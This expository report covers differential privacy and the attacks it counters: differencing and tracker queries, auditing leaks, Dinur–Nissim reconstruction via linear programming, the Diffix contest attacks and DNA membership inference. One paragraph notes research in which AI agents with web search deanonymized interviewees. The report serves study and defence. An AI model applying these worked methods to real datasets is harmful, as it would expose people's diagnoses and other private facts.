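# Differential privacy and the attacks it is designed to resist

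## Why published statistics can expose individuals

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about people. It limits how much any one person's data can change what a publisher releases, and publishers usually meet it by adding random error of a carefully chosen size to their results. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined it in 2006, and the United States Census Bureau later used it to protect results of the 2020 census. It addresses an older problem, which is that a few totals, even without names, can be enough to work out a private fact about one person.

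The problem arises whenever someone holds sensitive data and wants others to learn from it. The curator is the party that holds the raw data and publishes results from it, such as a hospital, an insurer or a census office. Its dataset is a collection of data about people, and a record is the part that belongs to one person, usually one row of a table. Analysts mostly want counts. A counting query is a question of the form "how many people in the dataset have this property?" Some texts, including *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017), divide the count by the number of records, which changes only the scale. A mechanism is any procedure the curator uses to turn the dataset into a published output. It can be as simple as counting rows and printing the number, though most of the mechanisms that matter later in this report involve chance. Some curators publish a fixed set of tables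 once, while others answer questions as they arrive, which lets an analyst choose each question based on the previous answers.

The curator wants to publish facts about a population without exposing anyone in it. A person is exposed when an attacker learns something about them that could be learned only because their record is in the data. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, readers learn something about every smoker they know, but Dwork, Smith and colleagues, in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, do not count this as a breach, because readers would have learned it even if a given smoker had stayed out of the study. Attackers usually also have auxiliary information, meaning what they already know from other sources, such as a colleague's birthday, a neighbour's trip to the clinic or an entry in a public register.

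### Removing names

Records can identify people even after names and addresses are removed. In the 1990s the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission released the medical records of about 135,000 state employees and their relatives with those details deleted. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars and looked up the governor, William Weld. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that six voters had his birth date, three of those were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code. His birth date, sex and ZIP code were therefore enough to find his diagnoses and prescriptions in the released records.

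Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, points out that the voter list used to identify Weld covered only about 55% of Cambridge residents, so it could not rule out an unregistered man with the same birth date and ZIP code. The match was certain only because Weld had collapsed in public and newspapers had reported his hospital stay. This is a fair objection to the claim that a stranger could have found any patient that way. But removing names still failed to protect Weld, since newspaper reports are auxiliary information too, and the Commission had no control over what people had read.

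Searching for such clues now takes much less effort than it used to. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, gave ordinary AI models web search and a few plain instructions, and the models linked 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works. A later automated effort on the same interviews identified 9 of 33 scientists, according to *AgentDoxx* (2026).

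### Two totals and a subtraction

A more careful curator keeps the records private and publishes only totals. The lecture notes *Reconstruction Attacks* (Wu, 2021) give an example of how this fails. An insurer covers an employer's staff and answers the employer's counting queries about them. Suppose only one employee started work on 3 March. The employer asks how many employees who joined before 3 March have a certain stigmatised medical condition, and the answer is 417. It then asks the same about employees who joined before 4 March, and the answer is 418, so the employer learns that the person who started on 3 March has the condition.

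She has the condition. To see why there is no doubt about it, let *s* stand for her secret, 1 if she has the condition and 0 if she does not. Both totals add up the same secrets for everyone who joined earlier, and the later total also includes hers, so

418 − 417 = *s* = 1.

If both answers had been 417, the employer would have been just as certain that she is healthy. Comparing answers in this way is called a differencing attack. The size of the groups gives no protection, because answers of 41,700 and 41,701 would have been just as revealing. The insurer's computers worked properly and no data leaked from them, so encrypting the records would not have helped either. The employer needed only exact answers, some freedom to choose overlapping groups, and one piece of auxiliary information that any personnel office has on file.

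The hiring-date example is a good one because its questions look like routine business statistics. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives a more blatant version, pairing "how many people in the database have the sickle cell trait?" with the same question about people "not named X". Differencing attacks also occur outside textbooks. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*, a reading list for a course on privacy, includes one on the Israeli census that Ziv described in 2013.

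### Refusing to answer

Many curators withhold small counts or replace them with "less than 5". This stops the employer from finding out directly how many staff with her birthday and ZIP code have the condition, but it doesn't suppress the counts of 417 and 418, because both are large.

The curator could also refuse questions about nearly everyone, since an attacker can learn about a small group by subtracting the rest from the whole. In 1979 Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* that refusing questions about both very small and very large groups still doesn't protect individuals. Their example is an invented college database of 12 people that answers a question only if it covers between 2 and 10 of them. The attacker wants the salary of Dodd, the only female professor of computer science. The system refuses a question about female computer science professors because it covers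 only one person. The attacker instead asks for the combined salary of all five women, $90,000, and the combined salary of the four women who are not computer science professors, $75,000, then subtracts to find that Dodd earns $15,000.

That attack relies on splitting up a description of Dodd. A more general one needs no such description. Call the number of records *n* and the smallest permitted group *k*, and pick any group *T* that has at least 2*k* and at most *n* − 2*k* members; Denning and colleagues call such a group a tracker. Write *q* for the answer to a count or a sum. The attacker finds *Q*, the total over the whole database, by adding the answer for *T* to the answer for everyone outside *T*. Then for any group *C* that is too small to ask about,

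*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *Q*.

The two questions on the right are large enough to pass. Together they count the members of *C* twice and everybody else once, so subtracting the total for everybody leaves the total for *C*. With the college's seven men as the tracker, the total salary for *C* is $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000, which is $15,000 again. Denning and colleagues proved that a tracker always exists if the database has at least 4*k* records in at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes. Useful databases tend to meet that condition, because variety among the people in them is much of what makes them worth studying.

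The curator could keep a record of its answers and refuse any question whose answer, combined with the earlier ones, would expose someone. Researchers call this query auditing. An auditor would have released 417 to the employer and withheld 418.

Refusing to answer a query can reveal the data the refusal was meant to protect. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives an example from Kobbi Nissim. Three people each have a secret number, and an analyst learns that the numbers add up to 15. The analyst then asks for the largest of the three. If it were 7, the answer would not show who has it or what the other two numbers are, so the auditor could safely allow it. The answer would reveal all three numbers only if the largest is 5, because then each must be 5. An analyst who is refused can work this out and so learn all three numbers.

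An auditor can close this leak by deciding from the past questions and answers alone, without looking at the secret values. The analyst could then predict each refusal and would learn nothing from it. But once the analyst knows that the sum is 15, three fives are always a possibility, so the auditor has to refuse the question about the largest number every time, even when answering would do no harm.

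The other trouble is the amount of checking. Take four people with yes-or-no secrets *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, each 0 or 1, and three published sums:

- *x* + *y* + *w* = 1
- *y* + *z* = 1
- *x* + *z* = 1

Any two of these sums leave all four secrets undetermined, but all three together reveal every one. The last two sums make *x* and *y* equal, and they cannot both be 1 without contradicting the first sum, so both are 0, and *w* and *z* are 1. A real auditor would have to look for such combinations across thousands of questions and perhaps millions of records. In *Computational complexity of auditing finite attributes in statistical databases*, Jonsson and Krokhin worked out for which kinds of statistics a computer can do this check efficiently. For all other kinds, assuming a conjecture they find plausible, the problem is coNP-complete, which means that every known method has a running time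 that grows explosively on the worst inputs. Dwork and Roth add that if analysts can phrase their questions in a rich enough language, there may be no procedure that decides whether two questions form a differencing attack. The auditor would also have to treat all analysts as one person, because two colleagues can ask one question each and share the answers.

### What agencies did instead

Statistical offices needed to protect their data before a theory existed, so they developed practical methods. Adam and Wortmann (1989) surveyed many of them. Four of these methods come up repeatedly.

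Suppression means leaving out the risky cells of a table, usually those with small counts. An attacker can still use the remaining cells to work out a missing one. If a table gives a village 60 residents and the counts for all but one age group add up to 58, the missing count is 2. The agency therefore has to hide further cells to protect that count, and users lose those as well.

Coarsening means publishing less detail, such as rounded figures, wider age ranges or larger areas. Rounded to the nearest ten, 417 and 418 both become 420, so subtracting one from the other reveals nothing. But an employer who knows several other employees with the condition can leave them out of both groups one at a time. Once three are left out, the exact counts are 414 and 415, which round to 410 and 420, and only the woman who started on 3 March can account for the difference. Coarsening and suppression are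 still in use. Desfontaines (2026) reports in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the US Department of Commerce ordered the Census Bureau in June 2026 to prefer coarsening, use suppression only as a last resort and stop adding noise to its statistics.

In record swapping, an agency exchanges the data of some households with those of similar households elsewhere before making its tables, so that an attacker who finds a match cannot be sure it is real. Most records are usually not swapped, and a match on one of those is correct. Agencies also tend to keep the share of swapped records secret, so outsiders cannot calculate how much doubt the swapping adds.

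The last of the four, k-anonymity, is Sweeney's proposed answer to the Weld problem. The curator picks out the columns that an outsider could match against other sources, such as birth date, sex, race and ZIP code, and coarsens them until at least *k* records share each combination of values. Anyone who tries to match a person then finds at least *k* candidates, but those candidates may all have the same sensitive value. Sweeney's example table, with *k* = 2, has two records for black women born in 1965 with ZIP codes that begin with 0213, both of whom have hypertension. Anyone who knows that such a woman is in the table learns her diagnosis without knowing which row is hers. Combining separate releases can also remove the protection. Sweeney shows two coarsened versions of the same 12 records, each 2-anonymous, that single out individual patients when joined on the diagnosis column. Her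 remedy is to build every later release on the first one. A curator can do that with its own releases, but not with those of other organisations that hold data on the same people.

### Giving up exact answers

Denning and colleagues concluded in 1979 that a database cannot both keep individual values completely secret and give exact statistics for any group anyone asks about. One remedy they listed was to distort the data or the answers. If the insurer had added a random error of a few units to each count, it might have reported 421 and then 415, and the employer would have learned almost nothing by subtracting one from the other.

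It is much harder to say how large the error must be. An employer that could repeat both questions a thousand times, with fresh error in each answer, could average the error away. Varying the questions does not remove the danger, because attackers can recover almost an entire dataset from enough approximate answers, as Vadhan notes of work by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim. But too much error would make the insurer's statistics useless. It is also unclear what the error should achieve. A rule that let no reader learn anything about anyone would forbid the finding about smoking and cancer. A rule that protected most people would be easier to meet, but Dwork and Roth observe that the unusual people it fails may be the ones who need privacy most.

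## Reconstruction attacks: recovering records from totals

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how much error a curator needs to add to its answers. Their paper, *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*, considers a dataset of *n* people. Each person has one secret value, 1 if they have a certain condition and 0 if they do not. The attacker knows everything else about them, such as their ages and postcodes, and may pick any group and ask how many of its members have the condition. The curator's answer can be off by at most a fixed amount *E*. Researchers call these questions subset-sum queries because the true answer is the sum of a subset of the secrets.

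A reconstruction attack recovers the secret values of many individuals from published aggregate results. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) stresses that the attacker's questions can identify people by properties such as age or postcode instead of by name. If no two people share the same combination of properties, the attacker can specify any group this way.

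### Asking about every group

With *n* people there are 2ⁿ possible groups. Suppose the attacker asks about all of them and then looks for a list of *n* guessed secrets that fits the answers. A list fits if, for every group, its count of ill people in that group is within *E* of the curator's answer. The true list fits, so at least one exists. Dinur and Nissim proved that any list that fits is wrong about at most 4*E* people.

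With 100 people and an error of at most 2 in each answer, the curator can choose its errors so that no single answer reveals anyone's secret. It can answer 1 to every question about three people or fewer. For larger groups, it can raise counts of 0 or 1 to 2 and keep every answer at least 2 below the size of the group.

Suppose a list marks five ill people as healthy. One of the questions was about only those five people. The true answer is 5, so the curator's answer was at least 3. The list implies an answer of 0, which is more than 2 away from the curator's, so the attacker rejects the list. A list that fits can therefore miss at most four ill people, and by the same reasoning it can mark at most four healthy people as ill. The attacker gets at least 92 of the 100 secrets right, compared with about 50 from tossing a coin for each person.

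The general proof takes the same steps. Let *A* be the people who are ill but whom the list marks as healthy, and let *a* be the curator's answer about *A*. The true count is the size of *A*, written |*A*|, so *a* ≥ |*A*| − *E*. The list's own count for *A* is 0, and the list fits, so *a* ≤ *E*. Together these give |*A*| ≤ 2*E*. Let *B* be the people who are healthy but whom the list marks as ill, and let *b* be the answer about *B*. The true count is 0, so *b* ≤ *E*. The list's count is |*B*|, so *b* ≥ |*B*| − *E*. Therefore |*B*| ≤ 2*E*. The list is wrong only about the people in *A* and *B*, so it is wrong about at most 4*E* people. The attacker doesn't need to know who is in *A* or *B*, because they asked about every group.

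The proof assumes nothing about the secrets or about how the curator picks its errors. *What is Aggregate?* (2021), a textbook chapter based on course material by Jonathan Ullman and Adam Smith, uses it to calculate how much error is needed to resist the attack. To keep the attacker's accuracy to 60%, a curator must get at least one answer wrong by a tenth of *n*. In a dataset of 1,000 people, an error of 100 would make the answer useless for most purposes.

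*The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding* (Dwork, McSherry and Talwar, 2007) applies the result to the "noisy table" that many statisticians want, a single altered copy of the data from which they could later compute anything they liked. If such a table gave accurate answers about every group, an attacker could compute those answers from it and run the attack without querying the curator.

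Asking every question is impractical, though. A hundred people form about 10³⁰ groups, and a computer that handled a billion groups per second would need about 40 trillion years.

### Asking about far fewer groups

Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that a real attacker could run. It needs only a modest multiple of *n* questions, but the answers have to be more accurate.

1. The attacker picks groups at random, tossing a coin for each person to decide whether they are in the group. The proof in *What is Aggregate?* uses 20*n* groups.
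2. The attacker writes *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on for the unknown secrets. If the answer about a group is *a*, then the sum of the *x*'s in that group must lie between *a* − *E* and *a* + *E*.
3. The attacker looks for values that meet all these conditions at once. Trying every list of 0s and 1s would take too long, so the attacker lets each *x* be any number from 0 to 1. That turns the search into a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.
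4. The attacker rounds each *x* to the nearer of 0 and 1.

Suppose a list is wrong about *m* people. About half of them will land in a random group, where each ill person the list missed makes its count one too low and each healthy person it marked as ill makes its count one too high. The total discrepancy behaves like the score in a coin-tossing game, so it is typically around √*m*. The list can fit the answers only if the discrepancy never exceeds 2*E*, since the curator may be off by *E* in one direction and the list by *E* in the other. If √*m* is much larger than *E*, then some question will rule the list out. The number of people a remaining list is wrong about is therefore at most on the order of *E*².

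The questions have to rule out every list with that many errors, and there are up to 2ⁿ of them. Each random question has at least a one in ten chance of ruling out any particular one. The chance that such a list survives 20*n* questions is at most (9/10)²⁰ⁿ, which is less than 1 in 4ⁿ. Since there are at most 2ⁿ of these lists, the chance that at least one survives is below 1 in 2ⁿ. This argument covers lists of 0s and 1s, but the fractions in the linear program need a slightly more careful version.

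The attack succeeds when *E*² is much smaller than *n*, which means *E* is well below √*n*. With 10,000 people, √*n* is 100. If *E* is 10, *E*² is 100, far below 10,000, so the attacker should get all but a small share of the secrets right.

### An exact bound

In 2008, Cynthia Dwork and Sergey Yekhanin found a variant of the attack that gives a definite number, and Dwork and colleagues prove it in *Exposed!*. It replaces the random groups with designed ones. Each question splits everyone into a plus side and a minus side, and asks for the number of ill people on the plus side minus the number on the minus side. The attacker computes this from two ordinary counts, so the error is at most 2*E*. When the number of people *N* is a power of two, there is a set of *N* such splits in which any two people are on the same side in half of the splits and on opposite sides in the other half. These splits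 form a Hadamard matrix.

To estimate one woman's secret, the attacker adds the answers from the splits that put her on the plus side, subtracts the answers from the splits that put her on the minus side, and divides by *N*. Everyone else's secret cancels out, because the attacker adds it as often as they subtract it. This leaves her secret plus a signed average of the curator's errors. Because of how the splits are designed, the squared errors of all the estimates sum to at most (2*E*)², or 4*E*². Rounding gives the wrong secret only if an estimate is off by at least ½, which adds at least ¼ to that sum. So the attacker gets at most 16*E*² people's secrets wrong.

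For 10,000 people and an error of 10, the attacker gets at most 1,600 records wrong and at least 8,400 right. The attacker first adds imaginary healthy people to reach 16,384, the next power of two, and then needs about 33,000 counts. The curator's answers would look very accurate to an honest analyst. If half the people have the condition, a group of 5,000 contains about 2,500 people with it, and an error of 10 changes that count by 0.4%. If *E* were 100 instead, the bound would allow 160,000 mistakes among 10,000 people, so it would not guarantee any correct records.

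The attacker cannot tell which of the 10,000 guesses are wrong. That gives an individual only a little deniability, because the guess about a person picked at random has at least an 84% chance of being right.

The threshold of √*n* is awkward for curators because it is also roughly the size of sampling error. If the people in the dataset are a random sample from a larger population, their counts already vary by chance, by something on the order of √*n*. The attack can undo errors smaller than that, which are the errors a curator might hope to hide individuals with, since nobody would notice them next to the uncertainty scientists already have to accept.

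Dwork and Roth summed up these results in their textbook as the "fundamental law of information recovery", which is that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy. The number of questions an attacker needs depends on the size of the errors. With a small multiple of *n* questions, the attacker needs errors well below √*n*, while with all 2ⁿ questions, errors of a few per cent of *n* are small enough. In between, the error the attacker can tolerate grows slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of questions per person. The curator therefore cannot answer everything well and has to decide which questions matter most. Errors large enough to prevent reconstruction do not guarantee privacy, but a later section shows that carefully calibrated noise can sometimes protect people with errors close to this threshold.

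### Which statistics are at risk

Dwork, McSherry and Talwar showed that an attacker can recover nearly all the secret values even if the curator deliberately makes some answers wildly wrong. The attack works as long as fewer than about 23.9% of the answers are wildly wrong and the errors in the rest are well below √*n*. Each question asks for the sum of everyone's secret values, each multiplied by a random weight drawn from a bell curve. The attacker then looks for the list of secret values whose sums have the smallest total absolute difference from the curator's answers.

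The 23.9% figure comes from the shape of that curve. A false list differs from the truth by a random amount on each question, and the largest 23.9% of those differences make up half of the total. To make a false list fit better than the truth, a curator has to spoil the answers to the questions on which the two differ most. If it spoils fewer than 23.9% of the answers, the accurately answered questions still account for more than half of the total difference, and the truth fits better. Above that share, the curator can make this method fail. An attacker with unlimited computing time needs fewer accurate answers, 51% according to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*.

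Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson, Smith and Ullman showed in 2010 that ordinary cross-tabulations can be as dangerous as counts for random groups, which nobody publishes. These tables break the secret down by combinations of other attributes, for example by counting the ill people with blue eyes and brown hair. If a curator publishes such a table for every combination of *k* attributes, with errors well below √*n*, the attack works once the total number of attributes reaches roughly the *k*th root of *n*. For 10,000 people and tables that combine two attributes with the secret, that is on the order of 100 attributes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With tables that used only one attribute at a time, the attack would need about 10,000.

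Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2012), in *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks*, extended this to statistics that don't look like counts, such as the error rate of a classifier, a rule that predicts who has the condition. Whether the rule is right about a person depends on that person's secret, so its total number of mistakes gives an equation in the secrets. The attack also works on a regression, a formula fitted to the data. The fitted coefficients make certain sums over all the people equal zero, so each published coefficient gives the attacker one more equation. For regressions, the theorem needs about as many attributes as people, which limits it to unusually wide datasets.

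The threshold does not apply to some kinds of statistics. Suppose the curator publishes the number of ill people born in each year. If the attacker's list swaps the secrets of an ill person and a healthy person born in the same year, the list still matches every published count, so the attacker cannot detect the mistake from the counts.

Threshold queries, such as how many people under 30 have the condition and how many under 31, are a less obvious case. If everyone is sorted by age and paired with a neighbour, and one person in each pair is ill, then a list that swaps the secrets within every pair is wrong about everybody but changes no threshold count by more than 1. Exact answers to threshold queries can still expose people, as they did when the employer asked about staff who joined before 3 March and before 4 March. But for both kinds of statistics, a curator can satisfy differential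 privacy with errors far smaller than √*n*.

### Diffix

In practice, an attacker must describe thousands of random groups to a system that may not allow such counts. The start-up Aircloak tried to exploit this difficulty with Diffix, a commercial product that sat between an analyst and a database and added random error to each count. Each condition in a question added another layer of error with a standard deviation, or typical size, of 1. Listing the members of a random group one by one takes on the order of *n* conditions, which raises the total error to the order of √*n*, enough to make the attack fail. Part of the error depended on the data behind the answer, so an attacker could not average it away by rephrasing the same question. Diffix also withheld small counts.

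Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, found a way to select a random-looking group of clients with a single condition. Each query multiplied the number assigned to each client by a prime, raised the result to a power such as 0.7, and counted the client only if a particular decimal digit was below 5. This arbitrary calculation splits the clients almost at random because the digit varies irregularly from one client number to the next.

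They tested it between December 2017 and May 2018, in a contest in which Aircloak offered up to $5,000 for successful attacks. The data were 827 real loans from a Czech bank, and the secret was whether a loan had the status "C". They first attacked the 73 loans with client numbers between 2000 and 3000, using 3,500 questions. Diffix added an error with a standard deviation of 4 to each answer, but the linear program still got all 73 loans right. They repeated the attack on ranges of 110, 130 and 142 loans, the last with status "A" as the secret, and again made no mistakes. An error of 4 is between a third and a half of √*n* for these groups, so the attack works with errors closer to the √*n* threshold than the proofs guarantee.

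Cohen and Nissim also ran simulations to test the attack's limits. With 100 people and 2,550 questions, average accuracy fell below 99% when the standard deviation of the noise reached 5, and below 95% when it reached 7. With a standard deviation of 4, about 1,150 questions were enough for 95% accuracy. Each linear program took less than four seconds on a laptop.

The attack needs the client numbers in advance. In another simulation, Cohen and Nissim tried to recover those too, searching a range of 100 possible numbers, 12 of which belonged to real clients. The attack found 11 of the 12 and added no false ones. They had used exact counts to choose a range with many clients, though they think an attacker could find one by querying Diffix.

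Aircloak deserves credit for inviting the attacks, and it responded by banning mathematical functions on columns that identify people. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes how Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman got round the ban in a second contest in 2020. They grouped taxi records by the latitude of the pick-up point. Few latitudes were unique across the whole database, so Diffix did not treat the column as identifying, but within a subset of about 450 rides, each ride had a different latitude. They recovered, with over 95% accuracy, whether passengers had paid by cash or card. They also recovered about 90% of the social security numbers in a test column in full by attacking one digit at a time. Aircloak then banned arithmetic inside rounding functions.

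*Diffix Elm* (2022), which describes a later version, still lists the linear-program attack among the risks. The attacker would need to know an identifying text column that contains many random characters, such as a column of randomly assigned ID codes, so the attack works in far fewer cases than before. But each fix answered an attack that someone had already found, and none limited the total accuracy of all the answers, as the fundamental law requires. The United States Census Bureau reached a similar conclusion after it attacked its own published tables, as a later section describes.

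### What counts as reconstruction

An attacker can guess secrets correctly without using the published results. If 95% of a population is healthy, guessing "healthy" for everyone will usually be right for about 95% of the people in a dataset. Dwork and colleagues exclude such success by calling a mechanism blatantly non-private only if a single attack gets at least nine-tenths of the secrets right for every possible list of secrets. Guessing "healthy" fails this test because it does badly on a dataset of ill people. The Dinur–Nissim attacks pass it when the errors in the published results are small enough.

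That definition suits tables with one secret per person but is too narrow for other data, such as images and text. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, look for a broader one but leave open the question of what reconstruction is. Their main example is a dataset of photographs, half of the *Mona Lisa* and half of random citizens. An attacker sees a model trained on the photographs and produces a picture. Producing a citizen's photograph should count as an attack, but producing the *Mona Lisa* should not, because anyone could guess that it is in the dataset.

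Earlier definitions compared every attacker with the best fixed guess. Here the best fixed guess is the *Mona Lisa*, which is almost certain to be right, and no attacker can do much better than that. By this standard even an attacker who recovers citizens' photographs has done nothing wrong. Cohen and colleagues instead compare each attacker with itself. They take the attacker's output and check it against the real dataset, and then against a fresh dataset drawn from the same population. A mechanism resists reconstruction if, for every attacker,

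Pr[output matches the real data] ≤ *c* × Pr[output matches the fresh data] + *δ*,

where *c* is a factor not much larger than 1 and *δ* is a small allowance. They call this "Narcissus resiliency", after the Greek myth about a man obsessed with his own reflection. The *Mona Lisa* matches both datasets, so it doesn't count against the mechanism. A citizen's photograph matches only the real one, so it does. The test also deals with lucky guesses. If the data are random bits and the attacker names the values of ten of them, luck alone gives a chance of 1 in 1,024, and the attacker has to do noticeably better than that.

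The test needs a population to draw fresh data from, which someone attacking a finished model may not have. Cohen and colleagues suggest instead considering the length of the shortest computer program that can print the record. If a short program can print it with the model's help, and no program of similar length can do so without the model, then the record must have come from the model. The program has to be short relative to the record's complexity, because a tiny program can print "34" a thousand times without having extracted anything. No general method can find the length of the shortest program, so in practice people can only check whether several compression tools shrink the record, and those tools can miss a pattern.

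Four of the same researchers returned to the question in *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (Kaplan, Mansour et al., 2025), which argues that a definition of reconstruction also has to consider what the attacker knew beforehand. In its example, a mechanism takes a table of random bits and publishes, for each pair of neighbouring bits in a row, only whether the two differ. An attacker who sees only this output cannot guess any single bit better than chance. But an attacker who also has a longer list of candidate rows that includes the real ones can check each candidate against the output and pick out the real rows almost without error. It is hard to say whether that attacker extracted the rows or already had them.

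Kaplan and colleagues adapt the earlier test so that the attacker does not know exactly which population the data came from. They note that the result is not a definition of privacy, since it lets an attacker learn sensitive details that do not make up a large part of the dataset or of someone's record. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) still judges each attacker against its own baseline, and proves tighter limits on what attackers can achieve against differentially private mechanisms.

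These disagreements matter most when the attacker could already have guessed a lot. They don't weaken the attack on Diffix much, because the loan statuses were not public and neither luck nor a general pattern among borrowers is likely to explain 455 correct answers out of 455.

### Publishing half the records

Preventing reconstruction is also a weak goal, even when reconstruction is well defined. Suppose a curator with 10,000 records picks 5,000 at random and publishes them in full, with names. Anyone can then estimate a count for the whole dataset by doubling the count in the published half. For a group with 2,500 ill people, the estimate will typically be off by about 50, or 2%, and the worst of many thousands of estimates will be off by a few times that. These errors are large enough to defeat the efficient attack.

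No attack can reconstruct this dataset, even though half of the people in it have lost all their privacy. The attacker knows 5,000 secrets for certain, but the output contains no information about the other 5,000. If the secrets are as unpredictable as coin tosses, the attacker will get about 7,500 right on average, well short of the nine-tenths that blatant non-privacy requires.

Dwork and colleagues report often hearing people defend weak protections on the grounds that only a few individuals will be hurt. A curator who accepts that argument could simply publish a small random sample. Most people in the dataset would want a promise that covers them personally, but a limit on how much of the table an attacker can recover doesn't provide one.

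## Membership attacks: telling whether a person is in the data

A curator who publishes half of the records in full prevents reconstruction, but anyone can see whether a neighbour is in the file. In a membership attack, the attacker infers from published results, such as totals or averages, whether a known person's record was in the dataset. This is also called tracing or membership inference, and a later section applies it to trained machine-learning models. The attacker already has the target's data, such as her genome, and learns only whether the curator used it, whereas a reconstruction attacker starts without the secrets and recovers nearly everyone's. Learning membership is a much more modest goal, and Dwork and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes achieve it where reconstruction is provably impossible.

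The harm depends on what the people in the dataset have in common. If they are all patients at an HIV clinic, learning that someone is in the data reveals their diagnosis. Dwork and colleagues give the examples of drug trials and an abortion clinic's patient records. A census tries to count everyone, so learning that a neighbour is in it reveals almost nothing. But if the census office also published averages for people who receive a disability benefit, a membership test on those averages could show whether the neighbour receives it. Medical studies usually publish separate figures for ill participants and a healthy comparison group, so an attacker can learn which group someone was in.

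### DNA in a mixture

The best-known membership attack comes from forensics, where investigators may want to know whether a suspect's DNA is among the traces that many people have left on one surface. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, used SNPs, places in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. Most SNPs have two versions, A and B. A person has two copies of each SNP, so their share of A is 0, ½ or 1, while the share in a mixture can be anything from 0 to 1.

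For each SNP, the test measures how far the person's share is from the share in a reference population of similar ancestry, and subtracts how far it is from the share in the mixture. The result is positive if the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. A single SNP provides almost no evidence, so the test averages the results over hundreds of thousands of them and checks whether the average is clearly above zero.

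To try this out, Homer and colleagues mixed DNA from people in HapMap, a public catalogue of human genetic variation, so they knew everyone's SNPs. Two mixtures contained equal amounts of DNA from 41 and 47 people. In others, they diluted such a mixture with DNA from 184 more people, until each of the original contributors supplied only about 0.1% of the total. They then tested HapMap members against each mixture, using those who were not in it as the reference. In every mixture of more than 40 people, the test identified all the HapMap contributors and produced no false positives. It separated contributors from non-contributors just as well with 50,000 SNPs as with all 504,605 on the chip.

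In mixtures of two people, the test's false positives were all relatives of a contributor. An attacker who has only a mother's genome may therefore be able to tell that her son took part in a study.

The experiment was small, and its reference group matched the mixtures unusually well because both came from the same HapMap population. In another respect, it was harder than attacking a published study, because Homer and colleagues had to estimate the share of each genetic variant in a mixture from the brightness of spots on a chip instead of reading it from a table.

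### What the National Institutes of Health did

The result alarmed geneticists because genome-wide association studies, which compare SNP frequencies in people with and without a disease, can publish hundreds of thousands of frequencies for each group. On 25 August 2008, four days before the paper appeared, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of this research, removed files of these frequencies from the public part of its databases. Researchers now had to apply for access and promise to keep the data confidential. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium in England and the Broad Institute in Boston also withdrew their files.

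In a fact sheet published that week, NIH (2008) said an attacker would need at least 10,000 of the target's SNPs, and that it knew of no case of anyone using the method against its data. It added that the attacker would learn only that the profile was in a dataset, and therefore whether it belonged to the disease group or the comparison group. For a participant with the disease, this would reveal the diagnosis. Others thought NIH had overreacted. In American Scientist's *DNA Research Commons Scaled Back*, Brad Malin, who studied genetic privacy at Vanderbilt University, warned that the restrictions would hinder ordinary researchers looking for correlations.

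NIH reversed the policy for most studies in 2018. *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (Green, 2018) explains that journals and other databases had kept publishing summary results while the policy was in force, and that NIH still knew of no one who had matched a person to a study this way, except in research designed to show that it was possible. According to NIH's *Responsible Use of Human Genomic Data Informational Resource*, institutions that submit data can still choose to restrict access for studies of isolated populations or of rare or stigmatising traits.

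The lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety, because an insurer or employer who ran the test would have no reason to announce it. But it suggests that the attack was not common, and restricting access hindered research. In December 2025, NIH proposed new rules on which data need controlled access (NIH, 2025). According to a summary by CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance, the draft generally puts genomic data in that category, with exceptions where participants have consented to open sharing and the risk is very low.

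### The test on published averages

A simplified case shows why the attack works. Suppose a study of *n* people publishes the average of each of *d* yes/no traits, with yes counted as +1 and no as −1. Assume that half the population has each trait and that the traits are independent. Each population average is then 0, so a person's deviation from it is +1 or −1.

Write *y*ⱼ for the target's value on trait *j* and *q*ⱼ for the published average. The attacker multiplies the two deviations for each trait and adds up the results:

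*S* = *y*₁*q*₁ + *y*₂*q*₂ + … + *y*_d *q*_d.

A term is positive when the published average and the target's value have the same sign. In this setting, Homer's difference between two distances equals *y*ⱼ*q*ⱼ, so the two tests are the same.

If the target did not take part, her values are independent of the published averages, so each term is as likely to be negative as positive. Each average differs from 0 by sampling error, typically 1/√*n*, so each term has a variance of 1/*n*. The variances of independent terms add, so *S* has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(*d*/*n*).

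If she did take part, each average contains her own value divided by *n*. Multiplying that part by her value gives *y*ⱼ × *y*ⱼ/*n*, which is 1/*n* whether she answered yes or no. All *d* terms contain this small positive amount, so *S* now has a mean of *d*/*n*. The other participants' values still scatter it by about √(*d*/*n*). The distance between participants and outsiders, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

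(*d*/*n*) ÷ √(*d*/*n*) = √(*d*/*n*).

With 1,000 participants and 25,000 traits, outsiders score 0 on average and participants score 25. The standard deviation is 5, so the two groups are 5 standard deviations apart. The average for any one trait provides little evidence, because the target changes it by only 0.001 while sampling error changes it by about 0.03, but the score adds up the evidence from all 25,000 traits.

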